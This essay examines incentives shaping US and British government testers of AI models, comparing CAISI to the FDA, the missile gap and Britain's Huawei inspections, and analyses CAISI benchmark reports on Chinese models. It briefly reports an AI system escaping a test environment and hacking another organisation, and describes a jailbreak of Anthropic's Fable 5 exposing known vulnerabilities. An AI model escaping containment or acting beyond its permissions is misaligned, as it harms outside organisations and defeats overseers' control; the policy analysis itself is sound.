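A tester also has to think about its reputation. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the agency's reputation for protecting the public became a source of power, which gave its officials a strong reason to be careful even with large American companies. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety, although the company that wanted to sell it in America kept pressing her. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and in 1962 Congress strengthened the FDA's powers.

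Drug regulators who want to protect their reputations are more afraid of approving a bad drug than of delaying a good one. A bad drug has identifiable victims, while patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug often never learn that it could have helped them. An AI tester with a similar reputation to protect would tend to be severe with all models, including domestic ones.

CAISI has less of this protection. American companies need the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, and the public can see which drugs it has approved. CAISI can't block a model, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. The public can't fault CAISI for a lenient report, or credit it for finding a real danger, if the report is unpublished. Concern for their own reputations may still keep individual employees from being lenient. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff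 as among the strongest in Washington, and they would risk their standing with other researchers by hiding a dangerous result.

Fear of blame after an accident also encourages strictness. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped a test environment and hacked another organisation, and Anthropic and Meta then reported similar incidents. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a political group for AI safety, told Gold that a growing number of members of Congress considered the issue urgent. Closer scrutiny from Congress increases the risk to an official who cleared a model that is later involved in such an accident.

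Security agencies can even gain from alarming findings about domestic models, which give them a reason to ask for more authority. Gold reports that some officials wanted to move testing to the National Security Agency. Lutnick gained too, although he runs the Commerce Department, which promotes the industry. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), he had been out of favour until he restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, after which a senior official praised him for "fixing a problem". In July 2026, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, was asking Congress to increase its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The request covered far more than AI models, but an agency seeking more money for enforcement has little reason to play down a threat.

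### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The restrictions on Anthropic are the main counterexample to the claim that governments protect their own developers. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but it had more safeguards. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and met no objection.

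On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak. At least five other companies also called. The next day, by the Anthropic source's account, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Hours of talks failed, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter, signed by Lutnick, that imposed export controls. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use the models. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

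Accounts differ on whether the jailbreak justified this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The jailbreak had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a real hole in the safeguards and that the administration acted reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

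The government relented in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, and on 1 July Anthropic restored both models to their previous users. Bove reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release.

Transformer reports that CAISI probably tested the model a few days before the withdrawal and that its head, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's abilities, but that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome. However, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified to Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that this was CAISI's job.

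These accounts are compatible if CAISI supplied an assessment and ministers had other reasons for acting on it. Kessler had an interest in making the decision sound technical, since members of Congress were criticising it as improvised. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not given the decision the formal review that a licence would get. The government hasn't published CAISI's assessment, which would show whether CAISI had warned about Fable 5 before Amazon did.

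The withdrawal disproves the simplest version of the first premise, that the government always protects domestic developers. The American government was willing to hurt one of its most valuable AI companies over a safety concern. The withdrawal is much weaker evidence about whether CAISI is lenient toward domestic developers, because senior officials made the decision, CAISI's findings stayed secret, and no foreign model was involved. CAISI may have warned the officials, been too lenient, or correctly found that the jailbreak was minor.

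A second interpretation is that leniency depends on whether a company is in political favour. Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration for months. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had named it a supply-chain risk in response. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were less frightened by the model than keen to punish the company. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

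OpenAI's experience is evidence against the idea that the administration singled Anthropic out. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes this to show that Anthropic's case was not special. But the government treated OpenAI more gently. It made a request instead of issuing a legal order, and, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it approved a full release on 8 July, only 12 days after the limited launch. Political favour could explain the difference, but so could the fact that OpenAI agreed to wait before releasing its model, while Anthropic had already released Fable 5 and refused to withdraw it.

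The treatment of GPT-5.5 is a closer comparison. If it could find the same vulnerabilities, as Anthropic says, the government restricted one company's model and ignored another's on similar evidence. But one official told Axios that no other model exceeded the level of danger Mythos had reached, so a jailbreak of a Mythos-class model could matter more even if the first examples were trivial. A fair test would have applied the same jailbreak to both models and measured the most serious attack each could then carry out. Without such a test, the evidence fits political favouritism but doesn't establish it.

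If favour depends on the company, comparing average results for American and Chinese models could miss the bias. A tester might be too harsh on Anthropic and too lenient on OpenAI, and the two errors would partly cancel out in the American average. An outsider would have to compare reports on American companies with one another, and check whether a company's reports changed when its relations with the White House did.

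The episode also weakened the developers' ability to punish a tester by refusing access. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't share models before release. That should make leniency less necessary. But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could make developers less open with the government. The tester may then miss weaknesses it would otherwise have reported.

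### How the British tester compares

The British institute has been more visibly critical of American models than CAISI has. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This fits the argument about incentives, because Britain has fewer national champions, meaning companies whose success the government treats as a national interest. Its best-known AI developer, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

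However, the comparison is weak evidence that CAISI was lenient, because the British institute is also much larger. CAISI may have found fewer weaknesses because fewer people were looking, or it may have privately reported some that the developers didn't credit to it. The developers also decide what goes into the documents. They show that OpenAI and Anthropic tolerate some criticism from a tester and continue to work with it, but not how either company would react to a finding that threatened a release.

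Britain's incentives could change too. Al Carns, a member of Parliament, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers lost a tool they had been using when Fable 5 became unavailable in June. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised the country for putting safety ahead of building a competitive domestic AI industry. If Britain made that industry a priority, its institute would one day have to test models that its own government badly wanted to succeed.

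## Why a government tester may be hard on a rival's models

A Chinese developer has few ways to punish an American tester. CAISI can download Z.ai's models without asking, its staff are unlikely to want jobs in Beijing, and no member of Congress represents Z.ai's workers. CAISI therefore risks much less by publishing an unfairly harsh report on Z.ai than by publishing an equally unfair one on OpenAI. This gives CAISI less reason to be careful, but it doesn't explain why a tester would exaggerate. The usual explanation comes from foreign policy research, where *threat inflation* means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports.

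### How officials inflate a threat

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, examined how the Bush administration persuaded Americans that Iraq was dangerous enough to invade. Every assessment of a threat involves some ambiguity, so he needed a way to tell inflation from ordinary caution. He counts a claim as inflated if any of the following is true:

1. It goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
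2. It belongs to a pattern of assuming the worst on many questions that have little to do with one another.
3. It relies on a double standard that favours evidence for the worst case.
4. It argues in a circle, as when officials said that Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions showed he had banned weapons, and that the weapons showed his hostile intentions.

Severity toward a rival's models is a double standard of the third kind. A tester could also reason in a circle by assuming that a security flaw in a Chinese model is deliberate because the developer is Chinese, and then citing the flaw as evidence that the developer works for the Chinese state.

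Kaufmann thinks the White House succeeded partly because it controlled secret information. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on the war, the administration released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons but kept 40 caveats and dissents secret. Critics therefore couldn't cite the dissent of the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had concluded that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were not meant for nuclear weapons.

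Iraq also had almost nobody to speak for it in America, where politicians and journalists were afraid of looking soft on an enemy. Kaufmann cites a study of the 393 sources that television networks quoted on Iraq during two weeks in early 2003, more than half of whom were American officials. Only 17 per cent expressed any scepticism about the policy, and most of those were officials of Iraq or other foreign governments. Americans tended to discount foreign voices. In a December 2002 poll, they said by 52 to 36 per cent that they would trust the administration over international inspectors. Scholars still disagree about why public debate corrected so little, and *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005) offers competing explanations.

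Officials may also expect more blame for missing a threat than for a false alarm. An official who misses a real attack will probably face an inquiry, while one who warns of an attack that never comes can say that the warning prevented it. Officials may therefore warn about a danger they think is unlikely. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* adds that the benefits of an expansive foreign policy go to a few organisations, which have good reason to promote it, while the costs are spread so thinly that few people organise against it.

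AI testing fits this account only in part. The White House could hide dissents about Iraqi weapons, but it can't stop a researcher in Singapore from downloading GLM-5.2 and repeating CAISI's tests. However, an executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified way to measure the hacking ability of advanced models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If officials called a Chinese model dangerous because of a classified score, outsiders could test the model but couldn't check the score.

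### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies badly overestimated the Soviet missile force between 1957 and 1961, though they invented no evidence. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. That December, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they had reduced their projection for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200 launchers.

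By then the agencies disagreed so much that their next joint estimate, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, set out three different projections. The table gives these projections for 1963 and the matching ones for 1961, from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). It also shows how far the agencies cut their figures in September 1961, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

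| Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers | 1961 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, in 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, in 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, in 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later figures | about 4 | 105–120 |

Sources differ slightly on the true number in the early years. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives two by the end of 1960, while Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives only four. Either way, the Air Force's figure for 1961 was at least 50 times too high. The United States never had fewer missiles of this kind than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. The 1963 figure is a later American estimate for October of that year, published by the State Department. Even the lowest projection from 1960 was nearly double that number,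 but the joint estimate of September 1961 was about right.

The agencies went wrong mainly because they knew much more about the missile than about how many there were. They could monitor test launches, but the senior CIA analyst Sherman Kent called their evidence on production "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote in February 1961 that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the missile was too important for the agencies to have that choice.

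They also refused to treat a lack of evidence for missile sites as evidence that few existed. The Army's intelligence chief objected in 1960 that much of the evidence was negative and that rejecting it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right that a failed search is evidence, and it is stronger evidence against a large force than against a small one. Suppose that photographs cover half of the places where missile sites are likely to be. A single site has a one in two chance of being missed. If 20 sites are scattered independently, the chance that the photographs miss all of them is (1/2)^20, about one in a million. The Soviets could have improved those odds by choosing places that were hard to photograph, but a force of hundreds would still have been difficult to hide.

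The same reasoning applies when CAISI looks for hidden backdoors in Chinese models. A thorough search that finds none is strong evidence against many backdoors but weak evidence against a single well-hidden one. A tester that reports the same level of suspicion after every clean search repeats the agencies' mistake.

The Air Force would have received most of the new American missiles, and it gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. One would expect this if each service's interests affected its judgment, though the Arms Control Association cautions that the Air Force's motives are hard to establish. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the CIA had no missiles to buy and its figure for 1961 was also far too high. The CIA had consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, so its estimates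 probably weren't threat inflation by Kaufmann's first criterion. The Air Force's dissent of September 1961 is more suspicious, because the Air Force had seen the new evidence that persuaded the other agencies to cut their figures and still put the Soviet force at about 50.

Part of the public alarm came from an unfair comparison. Until January 1960, the agencies mostly estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and politicians compared that number with how many the United States planned to build. An AI tester would make the same error if it compared a Chinese model's best result in ten attempts with an American model's average.

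Politicians then used the numbers for their own purposes. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, briefed John F. Kennedy on Soviet missiles in July 1960, but in October Kennedy was still saying on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us". Day grants that the evidence was uncertain enough for Kennedy to side with the Air Force in good faith.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. Chinese AI companies also want people to believe their products are powerful, so they have little reason to correct a tester who overstates what their models can do. They're more likely to object if a tester says their models are easy to hijack.

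### The instruction to look for Chinese censorship

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". It is reasonable for buyers to want this information, but telling a tester to look for one fault in one country's models can produce a lopsided report even if every measurement is accurate.

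A Chinese model might give distorted answers to 30 per cent of questions about Chinese politics, and an American model to 3 per cent. On questions about American politics, the figures might be 5 per cent for the Chinese model and 10 per cent for the American one. A tester that asked only about China would correctly report that the Chinese model distorts its answers ten times as often, while one that asked only about America would correctly report that the American model does so twice as often.

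In 2025, CAISI also asked American models its questions about Chinese Communist Party narratives. This comparison guards against blaming a Chinese model for a fault that all models share, but it can't reveal a fault that only American models have. To find one, CAISI would need to ask questions whose answers might embarrass an American developer.

The Action Plan does include a political requirement for American models. As CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* explains, the plan called for the federal government to buy language models only from contractors whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and an executive order on the same day put this into effect. But an American developer that fails to meet its requirement risks losing a contract, while a Chinese developer that fails to meet its own can expect a published report from a body that tests for national security.

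Members of both parties in Congress want more of these reports. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for research that helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". His letter asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing research on all frontier models, not only Chinese ones. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in a letter that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). A tester that wants support in Congress can therefore please members of both parties by finding faults in Chinese models. If CAISI did stop publishing those findings, this incentive doesn't always determine what it publishes.

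### A proposal for assessments within 72 hours

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends in *Red Lines* (2026) that the Commerce Department issue a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese AI system within 72 hours of its release. By June 2026 the department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them weeks or months after the models' release, even though the technical work was already complete. CNAS also proposes a classified programme to attack Chinese models, twice-yearly reports on China's AI industry and monthly meetings with allies.

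A three-day limit would suit some tests better than others. CAISI can run a fixed set of known jailbreaks soon after it downloads a model, but measuring how well the model can hack requires repeatedly adjusting its prompts and tools. The first official report on a Chinese model would therefore probably be accurate about the model's weak safeguards but underestimate its abilities. It might look severe while understating the main danger. One advantage of a fixed deadline is that officials would have little time to pressure the testers or to hold back a report until it was politically useful.

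The proposal covers only Chinese models. CNAS justifies this by arguing that the most rigorous research and the toughest government action have focused on American developers, which exaggerates the risks of American models and gives Chinese developers "a free pass". The argument has some merit. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of the report, includes CNAS's complaint that the most careful studies of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon have left out Chinese models. CNAS also points out that the United States had imposed no sanctions on any Chinese AI developer since 2024. The report came out on 12 June 2026, the day the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

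CNAS wants testers to measure what Chinese models can do, not only how far they trail American ones, because rankings lead to complacency when the American lead grows and to "defeatism" when it shrinks. This is a good reason to publish absolute results, but someone still has to decide which results are alarming. According to the translation, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent on text questions from a virology test on which people averaged 22.6 per cent, and CNAS thinks Chinese models may rival American ones in their ability to help with biological weapons. A good score on written questions about laboratory problems justifies further testing, but it doesn't show that a user could make a weapon.

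Others can also exaggerate a fair measurement by repeating it carelessly. CNAS states in the present tense that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Its source is CAISI's September 2025 test, which was more than eight months old when CNAS cited it.

The Chinese publication that translated *Red Lines* introduced it to Chinese readers as a product of confrontational thinking, and argued that the report was using security threats to lobby for the suppression of China. But people in the accused country can also find a warning flattering, as with Khrushchev's missiles. The headline on Huxiu, a Chinese business site, presented the report as a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing ground on two fronts.

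### The two-way pull of export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and people on every side of that policy want evidence about whether it works. An obvious measure is how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, but people can use either a large lag or a small one to argue for almost any position.

| Interest group | Argument from a large lag | Argument from a small lag |
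|---|---|---|
| Supporters of chip controls | The controls work and should stay | China is catching up, so the controls should be tighter |
| Chip sellers | Sales to China do little harm | The controls have failed and only lose sales |
| American AI developers | Customers should buy the better American product | The government should help domestic developers compete |
| American businesses that use Chinese models | The models are too weak to be a threat | The models are good value, and a ban would raise costs |

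CAISI's superiors don't agree on which result they'd prefer either, so a tester that wanted to please the whole Commerce Department wouldn't know whether to overstate or understate DeepSeek's lag. In 2025, Howard Lutnick advertised the large lag as proof of American dominance. His department's Bureau of Industry and Security could make a better case for the extra enforcement money it was requesting from Congress in 2026 if the lag were small.

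Chip sellers probably care more about whether a Chinese model is dangerous than about how far behind it is. Anyone who runs an open-weight model needs chips, so Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, can profit when people use a capable Chinese model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed concerns about Chinese models in 2026, telling Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", as CNAS (2026) reported in August. Nvidia would benefit most from a finding that Chinese models are both good and safe. Unlike Iraq, Chinese developers therefore have at least one powerful ally in Washington.

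Some decisions about chips hardly depend on tests of models. In July 2025 the White House dropped its restriction on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. David Sacks said this would stop the Chinese company Huawei from dominating China's chip market, according to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, criticised the decision. They disagreed with Sacks about which sales would help China more, and a more accurate estimate of the capability lag wouldn't have settled that.

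Export-control politics therefore gives no clear reason to expect CAISI to overstate or understate the lag. The incentives are more consistent when CAISI evaluates safeguards. Chip sellers and companies that already use Chinese models would welcome a finding that those models resist misuse, but supporters of controls, American developers and most politicians would gain nothing from one. If CAISI is too severe on Chinese models, that is more likely to show in its safeguard evaluations than in its estimates of the lag.

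### When severity is justified

A harsh report may be correct, and there are good reasons to expect some harsh reports on Chinese models. Most of the leading ones are open-weight, so nobody can recall them after a mistake. Even the Chinese government seems worried about this. In July 2026, CNAS (2026) cited a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by not releasing them publicly.

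Chinese developers also publish safety results for few of their releases. This gives a tester less reassurance than good published results would, and the tester has to do more of the work itself. Missing results aren't in themselves evidence of danger, since a company may have run no tests or may see no benefit in publishing the results.

Chinese law also makes political censorship likely. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that could subvert the state. The rules don't apply to an American who downloads one of these companies' models, but the weights still reflect the training the developer used to comply. A finding of censorship in such a model is therefore unsurprising.

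Each of these reasons justifies being hard on a model only for a particular fault. If a tester combined these concerns into a general verdict that Chinese AI is unsafe, readers could not tell which of them the evidence supported.

### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Britain had to keep such concerns apart when it inspected equipment from Huawei, which British telephone companies used in their networks. Huawei owned and funded the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which opened in 2010, but the centre's staff held British security clearances and took technical direction from the government's cyber security experts. In 2014 the government set up an oversight board, which published annual reports on the centre's work from 2015. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later chaired the board, and a Huawei executive served as deputy chair.

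The board severely criticized Huawei's engineering. In 2018 it reported that it could give only limited assurance that Huawei's risks to national security were under control. Its 2019 report described one product that contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, so engineers could easily miss a copy when they fixed a flaw. But in the same report, the board said that the NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The board thus avoided the circular argument that a Chinese company's bad code must be deliberate.

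Huawei could also respond. It learned what the centre had found, could correct the defects, and had a representative on the board. In late 2018 it promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. The board replied in 2019 that it had seen nothing yet that made it confident Huawei would succeed.

The inspection still had weaknesses. For years the centre struggled to confirm that the source code it read matched the software running in British networks, so its failure to find state interference didn't prove there was none. No similar centre published annual reports on Huawei's European competitors, Ericsson and Nokia. Readers could learn that Huawei's code was bad, but they had no comparable inspection to show how much worse it was than the alternatives. The government had asked about only one side, as the Action Plan did with censorship.

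The government's eventual ban followed American sanctions, not new findings from the board. In January 2020, with the board's 2019 report already public, ministers barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the 5G network but let it supply up to 35 per cent of the rest. In July they banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered companies to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The board had published no new report between the two decisions, but in May American sanctions had cut Huawei off from the technology it used to make its chips. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer manage the risk of products built with substitutes. The American government and a group of Conservative members of Parliament had also been pressing for a ban.

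The reversal is therefore poor evidence that the inspectors were biased. It shows that a government can get a careful report on a foreign supplier and then exclude it largely for other reasons. Z.ai is less able to answer criticism than Huawei was, because it has no seat on a board that oversees CAISI. But outsiders can check CAISI's findings about Z.ai more easily than they could check the Banbury centre's findings about Huawei, because Z.ai publishes its weights and Huawei kept its source code secret.

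## American tests of Chinese models, checked against other evidence

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published five assessments of Chinese models, the last jointly with the British institute. Other testers who used similar methods mostly did not get more favorable capability results, as they should have if CAISI were unfairly severe. The safeguard results are harder to check because CAISI tested American and Chinese models under different conditions.

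| Published | Chinese model | Tests | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, including security and censorship | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 capability benchmarks, plus censorship in four languages | Best Chinese model so far, but behind the American leaders |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 capability benchmarks, plus cost | Eight months behind |
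| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 9 capability benchmarks, plus hijacking and safeguards | Six months behind, with "mixed" security results |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | A few hacking tests | Well behind the best American models |

### The two reports of 2025

In the first report, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. According to NIST, it solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. In a table that CAISI (2025) published that December, GPT-5 scored 73.5 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and V3.1 scored 40.0. The gap was much smaller in other subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8 and V3.1 scored 89.0. V3.1 also beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on both of the table's mathematics benchmarks, by 4 and 11 points.

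NIST also announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. It based this on a single American model, which cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. The comparison is useful to a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model, but it doesn't show that American models are generally cheaper.

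Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) points out that DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, in the week CAISI's report came out. CAISI could hardly have tested it in time, so the omission is less suspicious than it would be if the model had been available for months.

The December report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. This wording is slightly harsher than the scores justify. Kimi did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, but on another hacking benchmark, CVE-Bench, it scored 50.5 to V3.1's 36.7. It also beat Opus 4 by 5 points on graduate-level science questions and by 11 and 18 points on the two mathematics benchmarks. CAISI included these scores in its table but not in its key findings, which compare Kimi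 with Opus 4 only on hacking and software, where Opus 4 did better.

### How CAISI calculated an eight-month lag

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI published its results on 1 May. CAISI combined the benchmarks into one score by fitting its item response model to the scores of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. In the item response model, the chance of success depends on the difference between ability and difficulty. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. V4 Pro scored 800 points for ability, close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

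CAISI also fitted a straight trend line for each country, using least squares on the scores of the models that had beaten all of that country's earlier ones. The American line was ahead of the Chinese one by roughly eight months too. A trend line depends less on any one model, but if the two lines aren't parallel, the lag varies with the score used to measure it.

The report's scores show how large the difference in ability is, which a lag in months does not. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the report, scored 1,260 points, 460 more than V4 Pro. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

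What this means in practice depends on how hard the task is:

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance of solving the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same difference in ability produces a gap of 51 percentage points on a hard task and only 9 on an easy one. A tester could therefore make V4 Pro look close to GPT-5.5 by setting mostly easy tasks.

### Why three benchmarks produced most of the gap

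V4 Pro looked much stronger on some of the nine benchmarks CAISI ran than on others. The table also includes GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 74% | 73% |
| FrontierScience (expert science) | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 96% | 90% | 87% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 90% |
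| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 78% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | not reported |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by an average of 4 points on the first six benchmarks and 35 points on the last three. A tester could therefore use accurate scores to report either that DeepSeek had almost caught up, by publishing only the first six, or that it was far behind, by publishing only the last three.

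Brand and Lambert (2026) argue in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that the last three benchmarks explain V4 Pro's low overall score and may exaggerate the difference in ability. CAISI's weighting adds to the influence of these three, which together carry half the weight of the nine. Hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks counts three times as much as a mathematics benchmark.

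CAISI may have chosen benchmarks that make Chinese models look bad. If it committed to its suite in advance, as it says, it can't have added ARC-AGI-2 after seeing V4 Pro do badly on it. But the report doesn't cite a dated public record of the commitment, so outsiders have to trust CAISI about this.

The scores give some evidence against deliberate selection. CAISI built two of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did badly, but the independent ARC Prize Foundation built the third, ARC-AGI-2, and V4 Pro did about as badly on it. CAISI also built the three mathematics benchmarks, where V4 Pro almost matched GPT-5.5. Brand and Lambert object that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. But a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?*, a 17-benchmark analysis, gives official scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 that are about six points higher than CAISI's, so the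 different scoring seems to have lowered the American results as well.

Another explanation is that DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests. A developer can train on a public benchmark's tasks, or keep adjusting the model until its score improves. V4 Pro was only 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 34 points behind on PortBench, which is private. However, V4 Pro's largest deficit was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public, and this weakens the explanation.

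GPT-5.5 also had little room to lead on the easier tests. It scored at least 96 per cent on four of the first six, so even a much better model couldn't have beaten V4 Pro by much. This doesn't explain the small gaps on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, where GPT-5.5 scored about 80 per cent. Its odds of success there were only 1.5 and 1.3 times V4 Pro's, compared with 4.4 to 5.2 times on the last three benchmarks. (Odds calculated from averages like these come out lower than 14, partly because every benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.)

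Finally, V4 Pro may really be much worse at harder work. The scores of GPT-5.4 mini support this. CAISI chose that model for its cost comparison after excluding American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, so the two models are roughly matched on public tests. If CAISI's own hard benchmarks were biased against Chinese models, or if DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests much more than OpenAI had, V4 Pro should have scored below GPT-5.4 mini on CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench. Instead, it tied on one and led by 3 points on the other.

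The comparison suggests that V4 Pro's uneven results are normal for a model of its ability, whatever its country. A real gap in harder work, partly hidden by easy tests, explains the scores better than biased test selection does. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI may have tuned its small model to public tests too. CAISI also tested V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest of its score statistically.

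Brand and Lambert also criticise how CAISI elicited the models' abilities. CAISI gave every model a simple set of tools and a fixed budget, but developers train their models to work with more elaborate software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. They give the example of Bun, a widely used programming tool that someone had moved from one programming language to another with a million lines of changes, although benchmark results implied that models couldn't yet do such work. CAISI's scores may well be too low as a result, but American models could gain as much from better tools as Chinese ones. Brand and Lambert disagree with each other about how far behind the open models are.

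### Other estimates of the lag

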